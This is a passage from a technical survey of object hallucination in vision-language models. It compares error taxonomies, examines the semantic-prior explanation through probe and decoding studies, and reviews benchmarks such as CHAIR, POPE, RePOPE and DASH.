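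Many background errors come from flawed annotations or unclear definitions rather than from the model inventing objects. Bolya and colleagues examined Mask R-CNN's 100 most confident background errors and traced 50 to bad annotations, such as unlabelled doughnuts. Others depended on definitions, such as whether a mannequin counts as a person. Background errors almost disappeared on two datasets with very dense annotations.

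A badly placed box can also count as a background error. If a detector places a 100-by-40-pixel box 90 pixels to the right of a real button of the same size, the two share 400 square pixels of the 7,600 they cover together, an overlap of 0.05. TIDE records a background error and a missed button, although the detector may have recognised the button and got its position wrong.

A background error can also occur where there is a real object that the annotators didn't label. If they marked only the parasites in a blood-smear image, for example, a white blood cell that the detector mistakes for a parasite would count as background. However, Adeniji et al. (2026), in *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection*, interpret a background error as a sign that no real object exists at the predicted location.

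The opposite problem is more serious for vision-language models, because an invented object may not be labeled a background error if its box overlaps a real object. In *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection*, Poudel, Simon and Linte (2026) gave three models 1,125 frames from videos of robot-assisted prostate operations and asked which of seven listed instruments were present and where. They used TIDE's error types but only counted the errors instead of measuring their effect on mean average precision, which requires confidence scores that the models do not provide.

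Without special training, LLaVA-1.5 reported all seven instruments in every frame, for a total of at least 7,875 reports. The frames contain only 2,861 instruments, so at least 5,014 reports were false. Only 834 boxes were counted as background errors. Another 4,220 were classified as "both" because they partly overlapped an instrument of a different category. Using the background count alone to measure hallucination would therefore miss most of the invented instruments.

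Qwen2.5 did much better. It made more background errors than Grounding DINO, a conventional detector that accepts text descriptions (337 against 272), but missed fewer instruments (1,170 against 1,365). After training on similar frames, background errors fell to 133 for Qwen2.5 and 49 for Grounding DINO.

A TIDE label describes an error in a model's output but doesn't identify its cause. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) traces errors inside detectors and finds that the errors TIDE labels as localization errors come mainly from the component that classifies objects. The same applies to VHBench-10's labels, since a wrong colour in a caption may not come from poor colour vision. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries to label causes directly. One of its labels, "prior bias", is for answers that match what such scenes usually contain, regardless of the image. But a judge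 model assigns the labels, and a plausible wrong answer could also come from a blurred or misread object.

### Objects, attributes, relations and scenes

Work on captions more often sorts errors by what the false words describe. Early schemes had three types, object, attribute and relation, and later ones often add the scene. Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, define the four types precisely enough to label individual words:

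- An **object** hallucination is a nonexistent object. The label covers only the word for the object.
- An **attribute** hallucination is a wrong property of a single object, such as its colour, its position in the image or what it is doing. The label covers the object and the property.
- A **relationship** hallucination is a wrong interaction or relative position involving two objects, such as "mirror above the sink". The label covers both objects and the words that connect them.
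- A **scene** hallucination is a wrong description of the surroundings, such as "sunny" or "office".

If a caption mentions "a red umbrella" and the image contains no umbrella, only "umbrella" gets a label, because a nonexistent umbrella has no colour to get wrong. This prevents one invention from counting as several errors.

Papers define error categories differently even when they use the same names. Chen and colleagues use object, attribute and scene levels in their survey, but they put an object's number and location at the object level and relations between objects at the scene level. If a model incorrectly says "The mouse is to the right of the book", that is therefore a relationship error for Park and colleagues and a scene-level error for Chen and colleagues.

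*Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors differently. In SHEEP, its dataset of 20,000 human-written and model-written answers, "invention" means something that is not in the image, and "mischaracterization" means something that is there but wrongly described. Misread text and wrong counts have their own labels. An invention can be an object, a property or an event, so the label is broader than element existence hallucination.

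Annotators had difficulty telling invention from mischaracterization, and confusing the two was one of the main ways they departed from the expected labels. In one example, a model answered a question about a black sheep by describing it as grazing. A judge model had labelled the answer a mischaracterization, but all three annotators marked inventions. Detailed classification is also difficult for models. In *HalluScope*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to assign twelve types of hallucination, and it scored 59.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

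### One photograph, six wrong outputs

Suppose a photograph shows a grey cat on a sofa, with a lamp to the right of the sofa and a bare wall behind. The annotators have drawn boxes around the cat, the sofa and the lamp. A model that lists and describes the objects in the photograph might make any of six errors. The last column shows whether each error is an element existence hallucination, as defined in the previous section.

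| Output | VHBench-10 | TIDE | HalLoc | SHEEP | Invented element? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clock", with a box on the bare wall | Category | Background | Object | Invention | Yes |
| "Dog", with a box tightly around the cat | Probably category | Classification | Object | Mischaracterization | No |
| "Cat", with a box that has an overlap of 0.3 | Absolute positioning | Localization | None | None | No |
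| "Cat" twice, with both boxes tightly around the same cat | Counting | Duplicate | None | Miscounting | No |
| No mention of the sofa | None | Missed | None | None | No |
| "The lamp is to the left of the sofa" | Relative positioning | None | Relationship | Mischaracterization | No |

HalLoc and SHEEP apply to words, so neither has a label for a badly drawn box. If the model had put the wrong position into a sentence, HalLoc's label would be "attribute". TIDE, by contrast, cannot record a false statement about the lamp if the lamp's box is correct. TIDE is the only one of the four schemes that records the missing sofa, since the others label only what is in a model's output.

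All four schemes treat the clock as something close to an invention, but that agreement depends on where the box falls. If the model had drawn the box tightly around the lamp, TIDE's label would change from background error to classification error, even though the image would still contain no clock.

Two boxes around one cat are a duplicate because both mark the same animal. If the model instead wrote "two cats are sitting on the sofa", its output would describe a second cat that doesn't exist. That is an existence hallucination, even though VHBench-10 and SHEEP would label it a counting error.

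The misnamed cat causes the most disagreement. HalLoc classifies it as an object error, as does Chen and colleagues' survey, which gives apples described as peaches as an example of an object-level hallucination. Zhou and colleagues classify it as an attribute error. If the user had asked the model to find a dog, it would also be an existence hallucination, as in the security lock case.

The choice can differ even within a single study. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares a decade of vision-language models. It counts wrongly classified objects as hallucinations for the older models. The newer ones can answer follow-up questions, so the study can check whether a model has merely misnamed something, and it does not count those errors. The older models would therefore show more hallucinations than the newer ones even if both had made the same mistakes.

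## Why the invented object is usually a plausible one

A vision-language model describing a photograph of a taxi added a suitcase and a truck that were not there, both of which often appear alongside taxis. *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and attributes such errors mainly to the language model's expectations, not to failures of the vision encoder. A model's semantic prior is its expectation, learned in training, of which elements belong in a given kind of scene or screen.

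The argument that this prior causes the error has four steps:

1. The objects that models invent tend to be ones that usually accompany what is in the picture.
2. The vision encoder often registers correctly that the object is absent.
3. The language model's expectation outweighs that evidence.
4. The prior therefore produces the object.

### The odds of a back button

Suppose that 95 percent of the screens a model saw in training had a back button. Before the model looks at a new screen, the odds of a back button are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. Suppose also that the new screen has no such button, and that the visual features are five times as likely on a screen without one as on a screen with one. Bayes' rule combines the two:

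odds of presence = prior odds × P(features | present) / P(features | absent) = 19 × 1/5 = 3.8

Odds of 3.8 to 1 are a probability of 3.8/4.8, or about 79 percent, so a model that gives the more likely answer reports a back button. The image would have to favour absence by more than 19 to 1 to change the answer. If only half of all screens had back buttons, the same evidence would lower the probability to 17 percent.

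This inference is reasonable. If the numbers are right, 79 percent of screens that look like this one have a back button. The model is wrong about the other 21 percent, and a test made up of screens without back buttons includes only cases from that 21 percent.

A model can also go wrong by underusing good evidence. If the image favours absence by 100 to 1, the correct probability of a button is 16 percent. But if the model treats that evidence as only 10 to 1, the odds become 1.9 to 1 in favour of a button, and it reports one. Better visual perception would help when the evidence is weak, but not necessarily when the model underuses good evidence. Ren and colleagues' diagnosis is closer to underuse.

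Real models do appear to weigh the image and their prior expectations separately. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) tested eleven open models on images that contradicted those expectations, and found that the clarity of the image and the strength of the prior acted as independent cues. Blurring the image made the models rely on it less, whether the prior was weak or strong.

### Which objects models invent

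POPE, a yes-or-no test, provides evidence for the first step. Its questions cover three kinds of absent object: random ones, ones common in the dataset, and ones that often appear with what is in the picture. Ren and colleagues report precision and recall for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO photographs, and these imply that the model wrongly answered "yes" for about 6 percent of the random objects, 9 percent of the common ones and 15 percent of the co-occurring ones.

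Some training methods make the problem worse. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, studied captioning models that had been further trained to score well on similarity to human captions. On photographs of unfamiliar objects, this training raised the share of VinVL's captions with an invented object from 21.2 to 32.1 percent. Another model, OFA, described a dresser with something on top as having "a mirror on top of it" only after this training. Dai and colleagues suggest that the training rewards plausible phrases even when they are false.

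Plausibility alone doesn't prove that the prior caused the error, because objects that belong in the same place can also look alike. For example, a framed picture on a dresser is easy to mistake for a mirror.

### What the encoder registers

Ren and colleagues tested the second step by giving LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder alone the POPE questions that the whole model had answered wrongly. The encoder, CLIP, has a matching text encoder, so they could compare the image with the phrase "A photo of a [object]" and treat a close match as "present". CLIP answered 83.01 percent of these questions correctly, with a precision of 83.71 percent and a recall of 98.33 percent. They conclude that the encoder can detect whether an object is present even when the whole model hallucinates.

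However, the three figures imply that the object was present in about 82 percent of the cases. Most of these "hallucinations" were therefore misses, where the model said a real object was absent. In the remaining cases, where the model had invented an object, CLIP was right only about 15 percent of the time. Answering "present" to every question would have scored 82 percent, almost as high as CLIP. The experiment shows that LLaVA misses objects that its encoder detects, but it does not show that the encoder can tell when an object is absent. A stricter cut-off for a close match might have given a different result.

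Better evidence comes from probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal values. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the layers of LLaVA's language model to predict whether the object in a POPE question was in the photograph. By layer 8 of 32, the probe scored a randomly chosen present object higher than an absent one 95.8 percent of the time.

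The more relevant comparison covers only the questions that LLaVA answered with "yes". For these questions, a probe rated the invented object as less likely to be present than a real one in about 89 percent of pairs. The model therefore often contained information that could have prevented the error. However, the internal values that the probe reads also encode the question, so the probe may have partly learned which objects POPE tends to ask about when they are absent.

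Studies of other kinds of visual error suggest the same thing. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested ten models on images such as a blue banana and found that those that answered "yellow" encoded the blue as strongly as those that answered correctly. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) could read the visual evidence for the correct answer from a model's intermediate layers, but this evidence had little effect on the output until the final layers. These studies support the second step only indirectly, because the colour of a visible banana may be easier to encode than the absence of a button.

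### Answers with and without the image

For the third step, Ren and colleagues compared LLaVA's answers to the same question with and without the image. In one example, a picture shows Snow White with six dwarfs, and the model answers "seven" either way. They measured the difference between the two sets of answer probabilities using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases the more they differ. The divergence averaged 1.20 on questions the model answered correctly and 0.46 on those it got wrong. With the two distributions swapped, the figures were 0.58 and 0.28.

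The image changed the answer less when the model was wrong, as expected if the errors come from a strong prior. But weak perception would have the same effect. If the encoder provides little evidence, the answer stays close to what it would be without the image, whether the prior is strong or weak.

The comparison also leaves out most of the co-occurrence effect. Without the image, a model asked whether there is a suitcase has no information that the picture shows a taxi. Its text-only answer reflects how common suitcases are, or a bias toward "yes" or "no". On POPE, LLaVA's text-only answers were right 47.57 percent of the time, about as often as random guessing. In a long description, the comparison captures more of the effect, because once the model has written "taxi", that word is part of the text.

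### Suppressing the prior

Ren and colleagues also use the comparison to correct the model's output. Before a model chooses a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. NoLan computes the logits twice, with the image (l_m) and without it (l_u), and combines them:

l = l_m + α(l_m − l_u)

In NoLan-Base, the simpler version, α is 1. If the back-button model's odds of "present" are 3.8 to 1 with the image and 19 to 1 without it, the corrected odds are 3.8 × 3.8 / 19 = 0.76 to 1. The probability of "present" falls from 79 to 43 percent, so the answer changes to "absent". In this example, the image multiplies the prior odds of 19 by 1/5 and the correction multiplies them by 1/5 again, so the method keeps the prior and counts the visual evidence twice.

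NoLan-Plus sets α separately for each token, using the average γ of the two KL divergences:

α = 0.8 × (tanh(1/γ) + 1)

The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so the correction is strongest when the image has changed the answer least, and α always lies between 0.8 and 1.6. The adjustment is modest in practice, since at the average divergences above, α would be 1.59 for wrong answers and 1.45 for right ones.

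On POPE, NoLan-Plus raised accuracy by up to 6.45 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 7.21 for Qwen-VL and 8.38 for InstructBLIP, another open model. On the four MME subtests for existence, count, position and colour, LLaVA's total rose from 565 to 660 out of 800. Its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions, fell from 76 to 68 percent. With NoLan-Plus, each token took about 37 percent longer to generate.

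Most of the gain on POPE may have a simpler explanation. Ren and colleagues' baseline uses sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, give the example of a question about a cell phone to which LLaVA assigns "no" a probability of 91.2 percent and "yes" 8.8 percent. Sampling gives the wrong answer 8.8 percent of the time, while greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, is always right. Guo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, report greedy results for the same model on the same nine POPE settings. Accuracy in percent:

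| Photographs | Absent objects | Sampling | NoLan-Plus | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Random | 83.3 | 87.1 | 88.5 |
| COCO | Common | 81.9 | 85.8 | 87.2 |
| COCO | Co-occurring | 79.0 | 83.8 | 85.1 |
| A-OKVQA | Random | 83.5 | 88.0 | 91.0 |
| A-OKVQA | Common | 79.9 | 85.9 | 87.6 |
| A-OKVQA | Co-occurring | 74.0 | 79.6 | 80.4 |
| GQA | Random | 83.7 | 88.5 | 89.3 |
| GQA | Common | 78.2 | 84.6 | 84.5 |
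| GQA | Co-occurring | 75.1 | 81.2 | 81.5 |

Greedy decoding matches or beats NoLan-Plus almost everywhere, without suppressing any prior. Yin and colleagues' greedy result for random objects in COCO, 87.1 percent, also equals NoLan-Plus's, though the two teams' set-ups may differ in detail. Both methods wrongly answer "yes" about 2 percent of the time in that setting. The results may be similar because, when the text-only answer is close to an even split, subtracting it does almost nothing, and doubling the other logits makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding.

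Higher accuracy doesn't always mean fewer invented objects either. NoLan-Plus raised the accuracy of the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 83.70 to 88.63 percent because the model missed fewer real objects. But judging from the precision and recall, its wrong "yes" answers also rose, from 0.5 to 6.4 percent.

Bendre and colleagues found a similar problem in three related methods, although they did not test NoLan. The best known, visual contrastive decoding, subtracts the logits for a noisy copy of the image. It pushed the answer further towards "yes" for 96.5 percent of the objects LLaVA invented. Adding the same constant in favour of "yes" to every answer gave higher accuracy than any of the three methods. These results make the corrections weaker evidence for the prior explanation, but they don't refute it.

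### Where in the network the prior acts

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention heads move information between tokens, including from image tokens to the answer, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Researchers disagree about which part is responsible for the prior.

Guo and colleagues attribute invented objects to the model's feed-forward networks. They measured how far each part of LLaVA-1.5-7B pushed it towards the right answer on 50 POPE questions about objects that often appear alongside those in the image. Attention helped whether the final answer was right (+1.2) or wrong (+0.8). The feed-forward networks in layers 16 to 22 pushed towards the right answer when the model was right (+8.4) and towards the wrong one when it was wrong (−3.5). But only ten of the answers were wrong, and a push towards a wrong answer need not come from a language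 prior. Weakening these networks reduced the share of LLaVA's captions with invented objects from 49.8 to 46.6 percent, but raised it from 29.2 to 31.0 percent in the newer InternVL3-8B.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) concludes that models follow the image by default and that prior knowledge actively overrides it, mainly through attention heads. Disabling a selected group of heads changed 68 to 96 percent of the answers that models had based on prior knowledge. In a further comparison, it changed 1.8 to 40.6 percent of the answers based on the image. Disabling feed-forward networks generally had weaker effects, and the paper concludes that these networks amplify stored knowledge after the heads have selected it.

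*Believing Is Seeing* traces the visual evidence to a small set of other heads in the second half of the network. When these heads were removed, the model's answers followed the prior, but strengthening them corrected only 12 to 33 percent of the cases in which the prior had overridden the visual evidence.

These experiments mostly concern conflicts between an image and general knowledge. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) studied invented objects directly in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*. They picked 32 attention heads, starting from those whose attention to the image dropped most around invented words. Intervening on these heads reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 37 to 23 percent, but it also reduced the share of real objects mentioned from 78 to 70 percent. Part of the improvement may therefore come from more cautious captions.

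Low attention to the image does not fully explain why models invent objects. *HaloProbe* (2026) found that real and invented objects differ in average attention largely because of repeated mentions. The gap mostly disappeared when it compared first mentions only with each other, and likewise for later mentions. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) found that more attention to the image can accompany hallucination in one head and accuracy in another, and that the direction of this relationship can reverse between POPE and captioning.

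### Rival explanations

Several other causes could produce the same errors, and they make different predictions:

| Proposed cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Semantic prior | Models invent plausible objects more often than implausible ones, even when the image is clear |
| Weak perception of small elements | Inventions become more common as elements get smaller or blurrier, and less common with finer image patches |
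| Encoder differences | Changing the encoder changes the errors, even with the same language model |
| Poor parsing | Models that list a screen's elements accurately invent fewer targets |
| Training data in which the requested object always exists | Models locate whatever the user names, plausible or not |
| Agreement with the question | Models answer "yes" too often, and invent little when nobody names the object |

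Good evidence supports weak perception as a cause of invented objects. Dai and colleagues compared two encoders of nearly the same size, one that divides images into 32-pixel squares and one that uses 16-pixel squares. On COCO, the smaller squares reduced the share of captions with invented objects from 17.9 to 14.7 percent. This is compatible with a strong prior because, in the odds calculation, weaker evidence leaves the prior with more influence. The encoder differences that Wang and colleagues demonstrated with VHBench-10 fit the calculation in the same way.

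In *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what models see from what they expect to see. They removed one essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar, from the object in each of 452 photographs and asked nine recent models whether the part was visible. The models noticed that it was missing in 40 to 70 percent of cases, compared with 98 percent for people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol 47 percent.

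The models answered correctly on 94 to 100 percent of the original photographs, but this doesn't prove that they saw the parts, because a model that relied entirely on its prior would also get these right. Their wrong answers are more informative. When a part was missing, all nine models called it "clearly visible" more often than "visible but hard to see". A model with only a vague view of the image and no strong expectation should have chosen the second option more often.

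Luo and colleagues also probed the internal representations of Qwen3-VL-8B. The probe distinguished edited from original photographs with a score of 0.89 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the model's own immediate answer scored 0.82. This suggests that the model does not fully use the information it encodes, though the probe may have detected traces of the editing instead of the missing part. Three conventional detectors scored no higher than 0.64, so a missing part also seems hard to perceive.

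A tendency to agree with the question explains less, at least for LLaVA. In Yin and colleagues' test, the model answered "yes" to 39.2 percent of questions about COCO photographs, although "yes" was correct for half. It answered "yes" to 54.0 percent of questions about co-occurring objects in GQA photographs, so the bias depends on the images and the objects. Models also invent objects that the prompt doesn't mention. When Bendre and colleagues asked LLaVA only to describe an image in detail, half of its captions contained an invented object, even with greedy decoding. False prompts can still cause errors, which *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) links to as few as three attention heads in Qwen-VL.

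If models invented objects only because their training data lacked examples of absent ones, they should accept random objects as readily as plausible ones. On POPE, LLaVA accepted 6 percent of absent objects chosen at random and 15 percent of plausible ones, which counts against this explanation, at least for yes-or-no questions. The explanation is more convincing for models that have learned only to return coordinates, and adding absent targets to their training data would test it directly. If poor parsing is the cause, models that list the elements on a screen well should also be better at refusing absent targets, although a strong prior could harm both abilities.

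Agents that read only a text description of the screen also invent buttons, which errors in visual perception cannot explain. A semantic prior can explain these cases, and so can a tendency to treat whatever the instruction mentions as if it exists.

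## Testing for absent objects in photographs

VHBench-10 uses ready-made captions, but other tests of invented objects use the model's own output. Researchers count the objects a model makes up when it describes a photograph, ask it questions about an absent object, or tell it to draw a box around one.

### Counting inventions in a description

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, in 2018. It is usually applied to COCO, whose annotators marked the objects from 80 categories in each photograph. Hand-written rules pick out the words in a caption that match these categories and check them against the annotations. The measure has two versions:

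CHAIRᵢ = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

Suppose a model writes four captions that mention 20 objects in total. One caption mentions a nonexistent bench, and another mentions a nonexistent fork and cup. CHAIRᵢ is 3/20, or 15 percent, and CHAIRₛ is 2/4, or 50 percent.

CHAIRₛ rises with caption length even if the model's error rate per mention stays the same. If each object mentioned has an independent 5 percent chance of being invented, a caption with 4 objects has a 19 percent chance of containing at least one invented object (1 − 0.95⁴), and a caption with 12 objects has a 46 percent chance.

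Li and colleagues showed how much this matters when they gave five early models two similar instructions, to "generate a short caption" and to "provide a brief description". Each cell gives the result for the short caption, then for the brief description:

| Model | Average length | CHAIRᵢ (%) | CHAIRₛ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 64 / 91 | 10.5 / 18.8 | 32.7 / 62.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 25 / 116 | 6.7 / 9.2 | 9.5 / 31.5 |
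| mPLUG-Owl | 36 / 99 | 14.8 / 30.2 | 25.4 / 76.8 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 12 / 46 | 11.1 / 18.2 | 15.0 / 36.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 9 / 8 | 2.6 / 2.5 | 3.7 / 3.4 |

MiniGPT-4's CHAIRₛ more than tripled, while its CHAIRᵢ rose by only about a third, so longer descriptions probably account for much of the CHAIRₛ increase. InstructBLIP had the best scores but also wrote the shortest descriptions. CHAIR doesn't penalise omissions, and it doesn't count invented objects that have no COCO category, such as lamps.

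### Yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues designed POPE to depend less on wording and length. They wrote six questions for each of 500 COCO photographs, in the form "Is there a car in the image?" Three are about objects in the photograph and three are about absent objects, so the right answer is "yes" for half of the questions.

They chose the absent objects in three ways, which gives three versions of the test with 3,000 questions each:

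- **Random:** any three categories that the photograph lacks.
- **Popular:** the three most frequent categories in the dataset that the photograph lacks.
- **Adversarial:** the three absent categories that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph.

For a photograph of an empty dining table, the absent objects might include a giraffe in the random version, a person in the popular version and a fork in the adversarial version. A model that answers from its expectations would correctly answer no for the giraffe but wrongly answer yes for the fork, so the popular and adversarial versions test the influence of semantic priors. Li and colleagues chose these two versions after studying the captions of four models. On average, 42 to 55 percent of the invented objects in a caption belonged to COCO's ten most common categories. In photographs with a dining table, 56 to 66 percent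 belonged to the ten categories that most often appear with one.

InstructBLIP's scores imply that it wrongly answered "yes" for 16 percent of random absent objects, 31 percent of popular ones and 45 percent of adversarial ones, which is the expected order.

POPE's main score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that answers "yes" to everything has a recall of 100 percent and a precision of 50 percent, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7 percent. That could pass for mediocre eyesight, although the model has ignored the photographs. MultiModal-GPT did exactly this on the popular and adversarial questions, and LLaVA answered "yes" at least 95 percent of the time in every version. For this reason, a POPE result should include the share of "yes" answers:

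share of "yes" = (correct "yes" answers + wrong "yes" answers) / all questions

A share of "yes" answers far above 50 percent indicates a bias towards "yes". Wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers can cancel out, so a share near 50 percent does not prove that the model is accurate.

The same bias toward "yes" weakens the argument that POPE is more stable than CHAIR when the prompt wording changes. Li and colleagues found that LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 percent across four wordings of the POPE question, while its CHAIRᵢ ranged from 10.5 to 18.8 percent across four caption prompts. But a model that almost always answers "yes" will score close to 66.7 percent whatever the wording. Their comparison of POPE answers with captions is better evidence that the answers are meaningful. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions, and MiniGPT-4 mentioned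 only 5 of the 1,445 objects for which it had answered "no".

### Corrected labels

POPE takes its answers from COCO's annotations, which contain mistakes. Neuhaus and Hein rechecked the photographs for RePOPE and found that 9.3 percent of POPE's "yes" answers and 1.7 percent of its "no" answers were wrong. COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and had overlooked people in the background.

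Labeling errors are more common for adversarial objects, because an object that usually accompanies the others is more likely to be in the photograph unnoticed. In the adversarial version, 2.2 percent of the "no" labels were wrong and another 7.3 percent were ambiguous, compared with 0.3 and 1.3 percent for random objects. Bad labels can therefore explain some of the gap between the versions, but at most about 10 of the 28 percentage points for InstructBLIP.

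Neuhaus and Hein tested 17 models with both sets of labels. These five show how the ranking changed, averaged over the three versions:

| Model | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) | Wrong "yes" answers for absent objects, RePOPE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1 (1) | 91.3 (10) | 13.9 |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9 (3) | 94.2 (1) | 5.4 |
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 88.8 (11) | 88.2 (17) | 20.6 |
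| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7 (12) | 94.1 (2) | 3.9 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4 (14) | 92.9 (4) | 2.9 |

On POPE's original labels, the top-ranked model invented objects almost five times as often as PaliGemma2-3B. POPE had counted a miss when a model correctly answered that a scooter was not a motorcycle. Correcting the labels reduced PaliGemma2-3B's misses from 305 to 117.

The correction also showed that POPE had scored some invented objects as right answers. On the random version, the number of wrong "yes" answers roughly doubled for most models. For Ovis2-8B, it rose from 22 to 45.

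### Harder photographs

Most recent models make few errors on POPE, so its remaining label noise can be as large as the differences between them. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, looked for harder cases in a collection of billions of web images. One of their methods starts by adjusting an image generator until its output minimises

−log p("yes") − log(1 − p(object))

Here p("yes") is the probability that the vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the object is present, and p(object) is a separate detector's confidence that it is present. The result is an image that leads the model to answer "yes" but ideally doesn't contain the object. The search then retrieves similar real images and keeps those where the model also answers "yes" but the detector doesn't find the object.

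Across 380 object categories and three models, this search and a simpler text-based one found more than 950,000 such images. Many fit the explanation by priors, such as sheet music that led a model to report a cello, but others fit less easily. One model reported a leopard in pictures of beads, and another reported a dam in pictures of cartoon frogs. Augustin and colleagues suggest that the first case may be due to "leopard beads", which have a leopard pattern. An association like this can arise without the two objects appearing in the same scene.

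Augustin and colleagues built a benchmark, DASH-B, from the images that also fooled two further models. It contains 1,341 human-checked photographs in which the object is absent. PaliGemma2-3B, which rarely invented objects on POPE, wrongly answered "yes" for 59 percent of them. The rate was 55 percent for Ovis2-8B, 40 percent for LLaVA-OneVision and 23 percent for GPT-4o-mini. These rates are a poor guide to performance on ordinary photographs, because Augustin and colleagues chose the images to be misleading, but they show that a low error rate on POPE doesn't carry over to unusual images.

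Wording mattered more here than in Li and colleagues' test. Averaged over eleven wordings of the question, the original PaliGemma wrongly answered yes for 72 percent of the misleading images found for it. The rate was only 31 percent when the question was "Is [the object] in the image?", which resembles the model's training prompts.

### Questions that take the object for granted

People often ask questions that assume an object is present, such as "Where is the spoon?" rather than "Is there a spoon?" In *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2023) tested models on questions like this for which the right answer is "nowhere", "none" or a similar word. Such answers made up about 0.4 percent of existing datasets of questions about images, so they generated 29,500 new questions. They gave ChatGPT a caption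 and a list of the objects in the photograph, and it named other objects that the caption did not mention and reworded template questions about them. Human checkers judged about 92 percent of a sample of the questions to be valid.

The more lenient of the two accuracy scores accepts any negative word from a fixed list:

accuracy = answers on the list / questions whose right answer is negative

When the answer had to match the expected word exactly, all ten models scored below 10 percent on questions about absent objects, compared with 14 to 41 percent on ordinary questions. Under lenient scoring, the best result was 18 percent. Models trained to answer questions about images did worse when the absent object was closely related to the scene.

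Both scores exaggerate the problem, as Lovenia and colleagues acknowledge, because "There is no spoon in the picture" is not on the list of accepted answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, saying "nowhere" 10 times, denying the object in a full sentence 20 times, and inventing a location 70 times. Its accuracy is 10 percent, although 30 of its answers were right. NOPE's low scores are best read as a historical result about models that mostly gave short answers.

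### Asking for a box around something absent

A request for a box also takes the object for granted. The simplest measure is the share of absent targets for which a model nevertheless draws a box:

false-positive rate = absent targets with at least one box / all absent targets

A standard detection test can miss this error. Suppose a model is given ten photographs, five with a dog and five without, and draws one box in each, correctly marking the dog wherever there is one. If the testers ask for dogs only in the photographs that contain them, precision and recall are both 100 percent. If they ask about all ten, precision falls to 50 percent, and the false-positive rate is 100 percent. Jiang and colleagues' comparison on COCO, described earlier, could not have detected such a model.

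Average precision can hide false detections even if the test includes categories absent from the photograph, because it depends on how a detector ranks its boxes, not on how many it would report in use. Suppose a detector draws five correct boxes around dogs, each scored 0.9, and five boxes where there is no dog, each scored 0.6. The correct boxes all rank first, so average precision is perfect, but a user who sets the threshold at 0.5 still gets all five false boxes.

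Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, found this pattern in practice. An open-vocabulary detector takes category names as text, so a rescue team can use it to search for anything from a person to a lost glove. The researchers ran four of these detectors, none specially trained on forests, on 4,400 forest images without people and counted "person" boxes with a score of at least 0.25.

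| Detector | Average precision for "person", all test images | False boxes, "person" only | False boxes, belongings also named | Images with a false box, belongings also named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO | 57.8 | 3,977 | 1,467 | 27 |
| GLIP | 56.8 | 89,942 | 91,457 | 100 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 54.3 | 3,686 | 2,642 | 43 |
| OWLv2 | 58.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GLIP and OWLv2 have nearly the same average precision, but at a score threshold of 0.25, GLIP reported about 21 nonexistent people per image and OWLv2 reported none. This doesn't make OWLv2 the better detector, because the two detectors' scores are not on the same scale and the threshold might also exclude many of the real people OWLv2 could find.

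About three-quarters of GroundingDINO's false boxes in the "person"-only test overlapped a jacket, bag or other belonging, while most of GLIP's were on empty background. When the prompt also named clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags, GroundingDINO's false boxes fell by almost two-thirds. Kim and colleagues suggest that the detector could then label a jacket as a jacket instead of a person, though they say their results don't prove this. *The Cost of Omission* (2026) found that naming other objects that were in the image raised one detector's average precision by 12.4 points, while naming absent ones had little effect. A detector's false-positive rate therefore applies only to a particular prompt and threshold.

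### Scoring presence and position together

Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, built absent targets into their main score. SAM 3 is a model from Meta that outlines everything in an image that matches a short phrase, such as "striped cat". Their benchmark, SA-Co, includes phrases that are absent but hard to rule out. The score counts only predictions with a confidence above 0.5 and multiplies two parts:

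cgF₁ = 100 × pmF₁ × MCC

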